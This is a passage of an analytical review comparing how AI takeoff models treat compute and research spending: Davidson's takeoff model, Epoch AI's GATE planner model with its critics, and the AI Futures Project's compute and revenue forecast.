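| Semiconductor industry revenue | 6% (2012–2020), 18% (2018–2020) | 5–20% |
| TSMC revenue | 14% (2011–2021), 29% (2019–2021) | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory (2 to 5 years) | 14–35% | 10–25% |

He considers the industry's overall revenue the least informative, because weak demand may have held it back. He averages the midpoints of his ranges for the other three, 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, to get about 22%. He would be surprised by a true figure below 10% or above 40%.

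Each of the three comparisons has a weakness. TSMC can grow by taking customers and experienced staff from its rivals, which the industry as a whole cannot do. It also increased its workforce by only 8% a year, and Davidson doubts that output could grow at 30% for long without faster hiring. Wartime governments converted existing factories to make munitions, but nobody can convert a car factory to make advanced chips. The last comparison assumes that the number of chip factories doubles in the time it takes to build one, as if each existing factory could train the staff for another. Davidson thinks this is aggressive. The average of the three, 22%, is a reasonable guess but much less precise than it looks.

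He also considered the market for AI chips, which was growing at about 30%, but gave this little weight because AI chips were probably displacing other chips instead of adding to total production. That objection would take a long time to matter. On his figures AI chips made up less than 4% of semiconductor revenue. Even if total revenue stayed flat, sales of AI chips could grow almost fourteenfold before they made up half of it, and at a rate of 30% that would take nearly nine years. (He counts the difficulty of switching production to AI chips as one of the uncertainties in the run's share, so the 75% may include some of this growth.)

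Spending since then has grown much faster than 22%. Epoch AI estimates AI capital expenditure at nearly $1 trillion a year. If half of that pays for chips, AI chip sales have risen 25-fold from Davidson's $20 billion in about four years, a growth rate of 80%. Higher prices and a shift in production from other chips to AI chips may account for much of the difference, so 22% could still be right as an estimate of how fast factories can expand. But it looks too low as a forecast of spending, at least while production can still shift to AI chips.

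### How long one run can outgrow the rest

Davidson assumes that the largest run could use at most about 10% of the FLOP that the world's chips can perform in a year. To see how far developers were from this limit, he commissioned an estimate of the world total from Drew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Lohn spent about ten hours on it and estimated 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year for discrete graphics chips, the separate processors that AI developers use. Including the graphics chips built into laptops and similar devices doubled the figure, and including the many weaker processors in devices such as phones raised it to 2 × 10²⁹. Davidson thinks any of these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

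One tenth of this range is 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest published run in July 2022 used about 2 × 10²⁴, so there was room for an increase of 3 to 4 OOMs. Davidson expects spending on the largest run to grow 400-fold by 2030 while the supply of chips grows only fivefold. The difference uses up almost 2 of those OOMs. That leaves 1 to 2 OOMs in 2030, and the model's median is about 1 because it counts only discrete graphics chips.

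If the share starts s orders of magnitude below its limit and grows at rate g, it reaches the limit after 2.3 × s / g years.

| Room left | At 55% | At 75% | At 110% | At 450% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 4.2 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 0.5 years |
| 2 OOMs | 8.4 years | 6.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.0 years |
| 3 OOMs | 12.6 years | 9.2 years | 6.3 years | 1.5 years |

At 75%, the fast phase lasts about three years with the model's median room and about six years with 2 OOMs. Worldwide spending meanwhile continues to grow at 22%, so the cost of the largest run rises about 20-fold in the first case and 390-fold in the second. If the wake-up came in 2030, with the largest run at $4 billion, the cost would reach about $79 billion in 2033 or $1.5 trillion in 2036.

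The smaller figure is more plausible. With 2 OOMs of room in 2030, a $4 billion run would use 0.1% of the world's FLOP. At the same price per FLOP, the world's total would be worth $4 trillion a year, several times the semiconductor industry's revenue when Davidson wrote. With 1 OOM of room, the total would be $400 billion. The larger estimates of room depend on counting chips in phones and laptops, which no developer could buy for a training run.

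The room to increase spending matters most when the effective FLOP gap is small. Davidson describes a single large buyer that contracts for most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a model with 100 times the computation of any earlier one. If the gap were 2 OOMs or less, that purchase could take AI from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Larger training runs today would reduce the danger of such a jump by using up the room before AI became very capable. But Davidson does not conclude that developers should scale up early, because larger runs might also trigger the wake-up and leave less time for safety work.

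### The ceilings

The model caps worldwide spending on FLOP at 10% of gross world product. Davidson starts from the roughly 60% of GDP that goes to human wages. If AI took over the role of human brains in the economy, people might pay a similar share to rent the chips. He reduces this to 10% because running AI involves other costs and the world might pay less for AI than for human labour.

The *Takeoff speeds report* is also inconsistent here. The question "Why 30%?" appears just after the 10% figure, and a footnote uses 30% to calculate that the largest run could cost 3% of GWP. But Davidson's summary caps the largest run at about 1% of GWP, which is what a tenth of the world's FLOP would cost if spending on FLOP were 10% of GWP. The 30% is therefore almost certainly left over from an earlier draft. A ceiling of 1% of GWP is four times Cotra's. Davidson goes higher because he thinks earlier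 systems would already be generating tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time anyone trains AGI.

In the example with a $79 billion run in 2033, the cost then grows at 22% a year while the ceiling grows with the world economy. If world output was $100 trillion in 2022 and grows at 3% a year, the ceiling is about $1.4 trillion in 2033, and the cost doesn't reach the ceiling until 2048. Under Cotra's ceiling of 0.25% of GWP, growth would slow in 2041. Davidson finds that his simulations usually reach AGI before spending reaches 10% of GWP. The higher ceiling therefore matters mainly because it removes Cotra's limit, and setting it at 2% of GWP would have made little difference.

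The two documents also give different ceilings for hardware research spending. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts it at 3% of GWP, about $2.5 trillion, while a note in Davidson's summary puts it at 1% of GDP. Davidson bases the 3% figure on chip companies' revenue being about six times their research spending (his own figures of $550 billion and $70 billion give almost eight). If chip revenue grew towards $30 trillion, research spending would grow towards $5 trillion. He halves this because the world spends only about $2 trillion on all research.

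The 3% ceiling corresponds to the abandoned 30% figure. Starting from $10 trillion a year on FLOP, the same calculation gives about $800 billion, close to 1% of GWP. So 1% is probably the later value, although the full report still gives 3%. Hardware research spending of $70 billion, growing at 17% a year, would take about 21 years to reach the 3% ceiling of $2.5 trillion and 16 years to reach the 1% ceiling of $1 trillion, so neither would affect a takeoff that lasts five years. The ceilings could matter if hardware research were defined more broadly. Research on computing and electronics as a whole comes to about $400 billion a year and, at the same growth rate, would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years.

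### Research spending

For both hardware and software research, Davidson estimates how quickly the budget could grow and how much progress the money would buy.

For hardware research spending, Davidson again looks at periods of urgent effort. American defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. From 2016 to 2021, research budgets grew 19% a year at Nvidia, 17% at ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, and only 4% to 5% at TSMC. He settles on 17% a year and would be surprised by less than 8% or more than 35%.

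From 2006 to 2022, each doubling of cumulative spending on semiconductor research came with 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar for graphics chips. If cumulative spending grew at 17%, FLOP per dollar would grow at 88%. However, cumulative spending includes spending from past decades, so its growth rate rises slowly when the annual budget starts growing faster. Suppose both have been growing at 5% and the annual budget's growth switches to 17% at the wake-up. The table shows the results for this case and for one in which the budget also doubles overnight at the wake-up. The table leaves out the diminishing returns that the model assumes as chips approach physical limits.

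| Years after the wake-up | FLOP per dollar, gradual increase | FLOP per dollar, budget doubles first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 52% |
| 3 | 36% | 62% |
| 5 | 44% | 68% |
| 8 | 55% | 75% |
| 15 | 74% | 84% |

The model includes only the gradual increase, which Davidson worries is too conservative. A developer about to spend $1 trillion on computing for one run would do well to spend $500 billion on chip research first if that doubled the computing each dollar bought. The whole industry's research budget was only $70 billion. But Davidson is not sure chip research could use so much money productively, since it depends on a limited number of specialists.

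The wake-up changes spending on software research much less. Davidson assumes that its growth rises from about 20% to 25%. Each doubling of cumulative spending brings 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so efficiency growth rises from 25% to 31%. The evidence for these inputs is poor. Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation estimates spending growth of 20% in computer vision and 36% in language processing by counting authors of machine-learning papers and adjusting for salaries. Davidson thought the true rates were lower but conceded that, if the estimates were right, he had been too conservative.

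The wake-up raises both spending on human researchers and the fraction of the world's computing that runs AI systems as software researchers. That fraction climbs quickly, to a limit of about 20%. This computing improves the algorithms for all training runs, but doesn't make any of them larger.

### What the model forecasts

When every input is set to Davidson's best guess, AI in the model could readily automate all cognitive tasks in 2044, and takeoff lasts about five years. Davidson compares this with 2050 in Cotra's framework, although her target, transformative AI, is somewhat easier to reach. He estimates that early AI systems bring the date forward by about six years, because they speed up research and enlarge the economy, and that faster growth in the share of world output spent on one training run brings it forward by about two. Other changes delay the date and partly offset these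 effects.

The best-guess date moves about five years earlier, to around 2039, if developers can make up for a smaller training run by running the finished model for longer on each problem. This would be possible because a developer with enough chips to train AGI could also run an enormous number of copies of it.

The Monte Carlo analysis runs the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. Its median date for full automation is 2043 in Davidson's summary and 2045 in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. Their median takeoff lengths also differ, at 2.9 and 3.6 years respectively, so the two documents probably report different versions of the analysis. In the summary, a tenth of the runs reach full automation before 2030, and another tenth do not reach it before 2100. With such a wide spread, the median does not have to match the run that uses Davidson's best guess for every input.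 For instance, the typical FLOP gap in the Monte Carlo is only 3.3 OOMs, because Davidson rejects combinations of inputs that imply AI already automates more than 1% of the economy.

### How much the spending inputs matter

Davidson ranks seven inputs as most important for takeoff speed, and none of them is a rate or ceiling for spending. The first is the amount of computation needed for AGI, and the second is the effective FLOP gap. The other five are how well research can proceed in parallel, the returns to software research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much the tasks still done by humans slow research, and how far running a model for longer can replace training.

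According to the instructions for the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the analysis behind such a ranking moves one input at a time from a conservative value to an aggressive one and keeps the others at their best guess. It then orders the inputs by how much each one changes takeoff length.

Davidson's simpler calculation, which ignores automation, helps to explain why spending ranks low. The training run's growing share of the world's compute covers 1 of the 4 OOMs in the gap. Growth in effective compute covers the other 3 at about 0.4 OOMs a year, which takes 7.5 years. Worldwide spending contributes 22 of the roughly 92 percentage points of that growth. If spending grew by 10% a year instead of 22%, the 3 OOMs would take 8.6 years, and at 40% they would take 6.3. Davidson also considers a gap of 8 OOMs possible, which would add ten years.

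Spending may still be important despite its place in this ranking. The ranking covers only the length of takeoff, and much of the spending that determines the date of AGI happens before takeoff begins. Changing one input at a time also understates the combined effect of spending, because a world that invests heavily in chips will probably invest heavily in research too. Davidson builds a strong correlation between these growth rates into the Monte Carlo.

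### Would it pay to spend this much?

Companies in the model invest without considering whether a training run will earn back its cost. Davidson regards this as a significant weakness and calls the model's assumptions about investment "hacky". He argues that investment should still rise faster than before once enough powerful actors see what AI could do, and he estimates how much faster without deriving it from their decisions. He accepts that takeoff could be slower if AI companies failed to capture the value they created, because they might then be unable to raise money for runs costing much more than $5 billion, even after a wake-up. GATE, Epoch AI's later model, derives investment from expected returns.

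The objection is weaker against the 22% than against the 75%. Most of the world's AI chips could run finished models for paying customers, and even fierce competition would not push prices below the cost of the chips for long. Worldwide spending can therefore grow as long as customers want more of what AI does. A training run, however, has to earn its money back later, from a model that rivals may match within months. A company has reason to put ten times as large a share of the chips into one run only if it expects the resulting model to earn more than the same chips would earn by serving customers. The chip shortage that Davidson expects does not give it that reason.

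In his simpler calculation, a $5 billion limit would remove almost all growth in training spending after 2030. Better chips and algorithms would then have to cover the whole gap of 4 OOMs at about 0.3 OOMs a year, which would take 13 years instead of about 8. It could take even longer, because companies that cannot afford larger training runs would have less reason to fund research on chips for those runs.

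## Epoch's GATE model: investment chosen inside the model

In GATE (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), an imaginary decision-maker divides the world's output each year between consumption and several kinds of investment. This division determines AI spending, and the model's inputs include neither a growth rate for that spending nor a ceiling on it as a share of GDP. As in Davidson's model, automation raises output, part of which pays for more computing. But GATE needs no wake-up, because its decision-maker knows from the first year what AI will be able to do.

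### What the planner decides

Economists call such a decision-maker a social planner. The planner controls the whole economy and tries to make its people as well off as possible. This is easier to solve than a model of rival companies, and it gives the same result as a competitive market in which investors receive the full benefit of what they pay for. GATE's planner divides output as follows:

**Y = L × c + I_K + I_Q + R_H + R_S**

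Y is annual world output, which starts at $110 trillion. L is the number of workers and c is consumption per worker, so L × c is total consumption. I_K is investment in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and I_Q is investment in computing hardware. R_H and R_S are spending on hardware research and software research. The planner also decides how to split the available computing between training AI and running it, and which tasks people do.

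Out of all possible plans, the planner picks the one that maximises

**∫ e^(−(β − g_L) t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt**

over all future years t. The fraction measures how much people benefit from consuming c. The rate β, 5% a year by default, makes later benefits count for less, and g_L, the population growth rate of 0.25%, partly offsets this because more people will be alive to enjoy them. The parameter η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much to someone who already consumes twice as much.

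No formula gives the best plan, so a program searches for it. The program starts from a guess and changes the plan step by step in whatever direction raises the total. With five free choices a year over 160 years, a plan consists of 800 numbers. The search can go wrong, and Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and see whether the result persists.

### From dollars to computing

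The stock of computing hardware, Q, is the number of FLOP that the world's AI chips can perform in a year. It changes at the rate

**dQ/dt = i × H − δ × Q**

H is the number of FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides, initially 10¹⁸. The variable i is the number of dollars that the hardware installed in a year would cost at ordinary prices. The depreciation rate δ is 30% a year, which Erdil and colleagues base on how long graphics chips lasted in the Titan supercomputer.

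The planner has to spend more than i dollars, because expanding quickly is expensive. The amount actually spent is

**I_Q = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × i × H / Q)^χ − 1]**

The difference between I_Q and i is the adjustment cost. The parameter a (2 years by default) sets how quickly the stock can grow before this cost becomes serious. The parameter χ, which is 4, sets how steeply the cost rises. The ratio i × H / Q is the new hardware installed in a year as a share of the existing stock. The table gives the resulting costs as multiples of the ordinary price.

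| New hardware, share of stock | Change in the stock | Average cost | Cost of the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | +20% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | +70% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | +170% | 39 | 125 |

Even replacing worn-out chips costs more than twice the ordinary price in this formula. (One of the paper's own illustrations seems to have its percentages reversed. It states that investing 100% of the stock per year, with a 1-year timescale and quadratic costs, wastes about 70% of the money, but the formula gives 27%.)

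The 2-year timescale comes from a sample of 635 chip factories, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years on average, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. GATE represents that delay as a higher price for adding computing quickly. Its planner can therefore always get more computing within the year by paying more, whereas a real buyer might have to wait for a factory.

Effective compute is Q multiplied by software efficiency, S, which starts at 1. Better software improves every chip already in place, but better hardware only improves chips bought afterwards. Research spending raises both efficiencies. For hardware, the growth rate is

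**(dH/dt) / H = θ × H^(−φ) × R_H^λ**

Here θ is a constant fitted to current progress, φ makes further progress harder as chips improve, and λ sets how much a larger budget helps. Software follows an equation of the same form. With λ at 0.14, doubling a research budget raises the growth rate by only 10%. Hardware research starts at $100 billion a year, which yields growth of 27.5%. Doubling that growth rate would take about 140 times the budget, or $14 trillion a year. Software spending has more room to grow because it starts at only $5 billion. Raising it to $500 billion would nearly double the growth rate, from 70% to 133%, until the easier improvements ran out.

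Finally, the planner can devote any share of the world's computing to the largest training run. GATE treats this run as continuous, so computing assigned to training in one year adds to everything assigned before. Erdil and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that training budgets grow so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total.

### Why expected automation raises investment today

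A two-year example shows how the planner chooses investment. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year without AI. In the first year the planner invests I trillion dollars in computing, which adds b√I trillion dollars to output in the second year. The square root represents diminishing returns, and b is larger if AI can automate more work. Consumption is 100 − I in the first year and 100 + b√I in the second. The planner gives the second year's benefits 95% as much weight as the first year's.

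The planner should keep investing until one more dollar does as much good when invested as when consumed. With c₁ and c₂ for consumption in the two years, this happens when

**(c₂ / c₁)^η = 0.95 × b / (2√I)**

| Expected automation | η | Investment in year 1 | Output in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little (b = 2) | 1.45 | $0.8 trillion | $102 trillion |
| Extensive (b = 20) | 1.45 | $12.7 trillion | $171 trillion |
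| Extensive (b = 20) | 3 | $5.9 trillion | $148 trillion |

Output in the first year is $100 trillion in every row, and AI has not yet earned any revenue. First-year investment rises from $0.8 trillion to $12.7 trillion across the rows only because the planner expects more from AI. A company that had to pay for computing out of AI revenue could not invest this way, but the planner can draw on the entire economy.

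In the last row, a higher η instead cuts the planner's investment by more than half, because people who will be much richer next year gain little from being richer still.

### What limits spending

In GATE, the wish to consume takes over much of the work of a spending ceiling. In models of this type, an investment is worthwhile only if its yearly return is at least

**r = β + η × g**

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the required return is about 8%. If AI makes consumption grow by 20% a year, the required return is 34%. The faster the planner expects people to get rich, the more an investment has to earn to justify consuming less now.

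Returns also fall as investment rises, partly because of adjustment costs and the small effect of larger research budgets. They also fall because tasks in GATE complement each other, so the tasks AI can't do limit the benefit from those it can. Suppose AI took over a third of all tasks and did an unlimited amount of each, in an economy that had no automation before and whose ordinary capital stayed the same. With GATE's default settings, output would rise by 50% if displaced workers stayed idle, or by 95% if they all moved to the remaining tasks. Adding more chips would not raise output further until AI could do more tasks.

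GATE also has physical limits. Hardware efficiency can grow at most 100,000-fold from its starting level, and progress slows steadily, falling to half its initial speed once efficiency has grown about 300-fold. Software efficiency also has a limit, which the paper gives as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. Total computing can't exceed 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, which is what chips could perform with about 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates. This is ten orders of magnitude above the starting level, so it doesn't affect investment in the 2020s.

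None of these constraints sets a fixed maximum share of GDP, and the planner can change spending by any amount from one year to the next. Most importantly, the planner does not have to start from what companies actually spend.

### The default run

In Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), the planner immediately assigns 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) put optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Neither document explains the difference, which could come from a change in the model or its settings.

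Erdil and colleagues estimate that large AI companies invested about $200 billion in 2024, roughly 0.2% of GWP. The planner's $25 trillion is 125 times as much and nearly equals the world's gross saving, which is about 27% of GWP. At GATE's default depreciation rate, ordinary capital loses about $29 trillion in value each year, so a planner who spends this much on AI must either let buildings and machines wear out or cut consumption sharply. According to Epoch AI, much of the money comes out of ordinary capital.

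The results for growth are just as extreme, with world output growing by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% at 50% to 70% automation. Epoch AI gives no single date for full automation, but finds that within two decades the world can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks, even with modest returns to research. For roughly a decade of this period, growth is 2 to 20 times its historical average of 3%.

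Adjustment costs account for part of the enormous investment figure. GATE's default inputs put the initial stock of computing at 10²⁸ FLOP a year, which would cost only $10 billion at ordinary prices. By the formula above, spending $200 billion on hardware in one year would add 128% to this stock, and spending $25 trillion would add about 545%. The planner pays 125 times as much for little more than four times as much hardware. So 24% of GWP is a better measure of how much the planner values expansion than of how many chips the world would end up with.

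The early acceleration also depends on how freely the planner can scale up training. The largest run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 0.5% of what the stock can perform in a year. If the planner assigned half the stock to training, the run would grow 100-fold in the first year. Davidson limits both a run's share of the world's computing and how fast that share can grow, but GATE has neither limit.

The training run does not have to grow much more than that before automation picks up. GATE's AI can initially do 10% of tasks. By default, it begins to learn more at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP of effective compute, and full automation takes 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP. As in Davidson's model, longer running time can replace some of the training, by default up to 2.5 orders of magnitude. A run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, 230 times the initial one, is then enough to start automating new tasks. With half of a rapidly growing compute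 stock assigned to training, the planner could do a run that large in the second year.

Epoch AI does not present any of this as its own forecast, and Potlogea and Ho consider growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely. The result also depended on investment that never took place. AI capital expenditure has since reached nearly $1 trillion a year, still only a twenty-fifth of what the planner would have spent in 2025.

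### Adding spillovers, uncertainty and idle workers

Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the results less extreme, and the default run leaves all of them off.

The first concerns spillovers from research. A company that improves chips or algorithms captures only part of the benefit, because competitors and customers also gain, so companies do less research than would be best for everyone. GATE represents this with an "R&D wedge", a number by which the planner underestimates the effect of research spending. The planner makes one plan for the entire period from this underestimate and keeps to it, even as research turns out better than expected.

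Potlogea and Ho set the wedge at 10 and found that initial investment barely changed. The equations suggest two reasons. The wedge applies to research and does not affect the return on chips and data centres. And λ is so small that if the planner treats $10 of research spending as $1, expected progress falls by only 28%.

Investor uncertainty has a larger effect on investment. In one test, the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can eventually do all of them. Together with the wedge, this uncertainty cuts initial investment from 24% of GWP to about 15%. In the two-year example, a planner who considered b = 2 and b = 20 equally likely would invest $7.2 trillion, compared with $12.7 trillion if b were certain to be 20.

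But 15% of GWP is still about $16 trillion. One reason the reduction isn't larger is that the planner finds out by building bigger models whether full automation is possible. Once a training run is large enough for AI to automate more than 30% of tasks, the planner knows that full automation is possible and invests without hesitation. It always turns out to be possible in GATE, because the model's "true" automation path ends at 100%. A real investor facing the same odds could lose the whole investment.

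The third addition assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over never find other work. This makes the remaining tasks a tighter bottleneck, as in the example where output rises by 50% instead of 95%. With all three additions, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% around full automation.

These tests cover only a few combinations of inputs. Among the planner's preferences, η probably affects investment far more than β. If consumption grows by 20% a year, raising β from 3% to 7% increases the required return only from 32% to 36%, while raising η from 1 to 6 increases it from 25% to 125%. These are the full permitted ranges for both parameters. The other large unknown is the computation needed for full automation, which users can set anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The largest run has to grow by about 7 orders of magnitude at the low end and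 about 15 at the high end. The higher requirement would postpone most of the returns.

### Does the world invest too little in AI?

Potlogea and Ho take the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending as some evidence that the world should invest more. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI after full automation. They argue that it could therefore be worth paying an enormous sum to reach full automation sooner, in which case current spending is too cautious rather than a bubble.

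The strength of this argument depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose an investment brings full automation forward by one year, from eleven years away to ten, and the extra year is worth $50 trillion. Discounted at 5% a year, that is worth $30 trillion today. At 34%, the return that GATE's planner requires when consumption grows by 20% a year, it is worth $1.7 trillion. To be worthwhile at that rate, investment on the planner's scale would have to bring full automation forward by much more than a year or produce large benefits before then.

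The $50 trillion is also an awkward measure of the benefit, because wages that pass from workers to the owners of AI are a gain for the owners but not for the world as a whole. The planner counts only additional output, which could be much greater than $50 trillion, since AI workers can be copied, or smaller if bottlenecks persist. Private investors do have a reason to spend money to capture those wages, and a company hoping to take the market from its rivals may spend more than is good for society. An economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI made a similar point about companies racing for a monopoly. The reviewer also doubted that the world does too little AI research, because companies ignore risks such as biological weapons, loss of control and political instability.

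Potlogea and Ho offer several possible reasons why investors did not spend more. AI companies may expect to keep only a small part of the benefits, although their test of the wedge suggests that this is not the main explanation. Investors may fear regulation or punitive taxes on AI profits. Nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work that requires robots. Investors may also dislike risks they can't quantify, assume the future will resemble the past, or follow what others do. Finally, the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't tell which reason matters most. They accept that the case for more investment has to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

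Their last explanation deserves the most weight, at least for a gap of this size. An investor in 2025 could not have turned $25 trillion into working data centres that year. GATE also assumes a planner who knows that enough computing will automate everything, and investors did not know that. If savers had shared the planner's beliefs, they would also have demanded returns of around 34% a year on ordinary loans, and real interest rates were nowhere near that. The gap therefore suggests that investors expected far less from AI, more than it suggests that they failed to act on what they knew. They may still have expected too little. AI investment has grown about fivefold since 2024, in the direction Potlogea and Ho argued for, but that growth doesn't support a 125-fold increase.

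### Objections from reviewers and economists

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin put the odds of the forecast 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that such growth would have to reach nearly every part of the world economy within two years, including mining by hand and low-skilled cleaning. Fradkin doubted that housing, clinical trials and politics could change so fast.

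They also thought the relation between effective compute and automation seemed arbitrary. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude of compute between two thresholds, and the data are of little help in setting either threshold. Benzell also objected that GATE treats every pair of tasks as equally hard to substitute for each other, so trimming hedges can replace driving a bus as easily as washing hair can replace cutting it. Fradkin replied that macroeconomists routinely make this assumption, but agreed that it matters a great deal here.

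The economist who reviewed the paper raised a related objection. AI might at first help experienced staff by doing routine work but later replace them, so how much humans and AI complement each other should change over time. Erdil and colleagues list this among the model's limitations. It affects investment because complementarity determines how much the planner gains from automating the first few tasks.

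Erdil and colleagues also acknowledge limitations of the planner. In the default run, the planner is certain how AI will develop, and the uncertainty addition only allows for paths on which progress stops early. A single planner cannot hold back a product for strategic reasons or build a data centre because a competitor did. The researchers chose a planner partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies will compete, and they hope to model markets later. For now, GATE produces no wages, prices or interest rates, so nobody can test it against the expectations reflected in financial markets.

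The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On not feeling the AGI*, was more concerned that GATE leaves out regulation, law and social resistance, which he argued will decide what happens if there is no rapid takeoff. These frictions would reduce the return on computing every year, whereas the investor uncertainty in GATE disappears once the planner has learned the truth.

Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper before its release, thought that GATE was too conservative. In *Comments from Ryan*, he praised it for modeling how AI revenue funds chip factories better than earlier models had. But he called some of its assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or more capable than people. Such AI might speed up software research enormously, or build chip factories much faster than humans can. When he ran the most aggressive preset, it gave a slower takeoff than his median forecast.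 He also found it hard to tell which of the model's many details affected the results.

The equations support much of his complaint. Research progress in GATE depends on how much money the planner spends, so better AI doesn't increase the progress each research dollar buys, and the adjustment costs stay the same however capable AI becomes. Once AI can do every human task without extra running time, a larger training run has no value. Potlogea and Ho concede that GATE can't represent a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms within months while the economy grows at a normal pace. To get several orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, a user would have to let the entire economy grow by more than 1,000%. They reply that GATE has critics on both sides, and take this as a reason for moderate confidence in rapid growth, well short of certainty either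 way.

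## The AI Futures Project: projected compute and extrapolated revenue

The AI Futures Project forecasts how many chips an AI company will have and calculates spending from that, whereas Cotra started with an assumed budget and multiplied it by the FLOP that a dollar buys. The project's first compute forecast, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, is part of AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027. Dean modeled OpenBrain's finances on OpenAI's.

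### From chips to dollars

Dean counts chips in H100-equivalents, each with the processing power of one Nvidia H100. He projects that the world's stock will grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or by a factor of 2.25 a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65.

The two manufacturing steps that limit chip production are advanced packaging, which connects processors to memory, and production of the high-bandwidth memory itself. TSMC had announced plans to expand its packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year. Dean expects it to double each year, but divides that by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Silicon wafers are plentiful at first, since AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two relevant production lines in 2023. That share could reach 40% by 2027, after which Dean expects a wafer shortage to slow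 growth in chip production to a factor of about 1.25 a year. This is close to Davidson's rate of 22% a year, which he derived from the growth of earlier industries.

The leading company's compute grows faster than the world's because its share rises too, from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. AI 2027 puts the growth in share at about 1.5-fold a year, so the company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold in three years. The share can't keep rising at this pace for long, because it would go from 20% to 100% in four years. Once the share stops rising and wafers limit production, the company's compute can grow only about 1.7-fold a year (1.25 from more chips and 1.35 from better ones).

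Dean converts chips to dollars by dividing the 3.4 by the yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar. He gives that improvement as 1.4 in one place and 1.5 in another, and his result, spending growth of 2.4x a year, fits 1.4. He assumes that somebody will buy the chips the industry can make, so he derives willingness to spend from the cost of those chips.

### What the leading company spends and earns

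| Year | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue minus compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1bn | $1.8bn | −$0.8bn |
| 2024 | $4bn | $6bn | −$2bn |
| 2025 | $14bn | $16bn | −$2bn |
| 2026 | $45bn | $40bn | $5bn |
| 2027 | $140bn | $100bn | $40bn |

Dean describes both revenue and cost as growing about threefold a year. In his table, revenue grows 3.3-fold a year from 2024 to 2027, and cost grows 2.6-fold.

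The revenue figures extrapolate OpenAI's growth from $1 billion in 2023 to $4 billion in 2024, with a gradual slowdown. Dean expects companies to pay high prices for AI agents that can take over the work of a remote employee. He also cites a study by FutureSearch, a forecasting company, of how long the fastest-growing companies took to get from $1 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue. No company has done it in four years, but the record time has been falling, and FutureSearch found that four years would be on trend.

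A second table in the same document, on how the company uses its compute, lists different costs of $12.5 billion in 2025, $30 billion in 2026 and $120 billion in 2027. These figures are harder to believe because they imply that the cost of using an H100-equivalent for a year rises from $7,500 in 2026 to about $11,000 in 2027, although Dean expects computation to keep getting cheaper. In the financial table, that cost falls from $10,000 to about $9,300.

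Only part of this money pays for training. In AI 2027, training runs take 40% of the company's compute until 2026 and 20% by the end of 2027, while research experiments grow from 4% to 35%. Based on the financial table's figures, spending on training would rise from $16 billion in 2026 to about $24 billion in 2027, far more slowly than total spending. The 2027 figure is less than a tenth of Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, so adding that ceiling would change nothing before 2028.

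The 40% covers more than final training runs. For 2024 it comes to about $2 billion, four times Denain and Wu's estimate of OpenAI's spending on the final runs of released models. Dean's figure includes OpenAI's attempts to train its next generation of models, which may explain much of the difference.

### Who pays for the chips

The leading company needs surprisingly little outside money in this forecast. If compute makes up 70% of its expenses, as Epoch AI estimates it did at Anthropic in 2025, the company loses about $12 billion in 2026 and roughly breaks even in 2027. Its losses from 2024 to 2027 total less than $30 billion.

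Data centre owners face large bills because they pay for the chips at once and collect rent over several years. AI 2027 projects worldwide spending on AI data centres of $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, the last being a little over 0.8% of GWP. Dean expects demand from AI developers with revenues in the tens of billions of dollars to drive the growth. He sets no limit on this spending as a share of GDP and does not check whether the cloud companies could raise the money.

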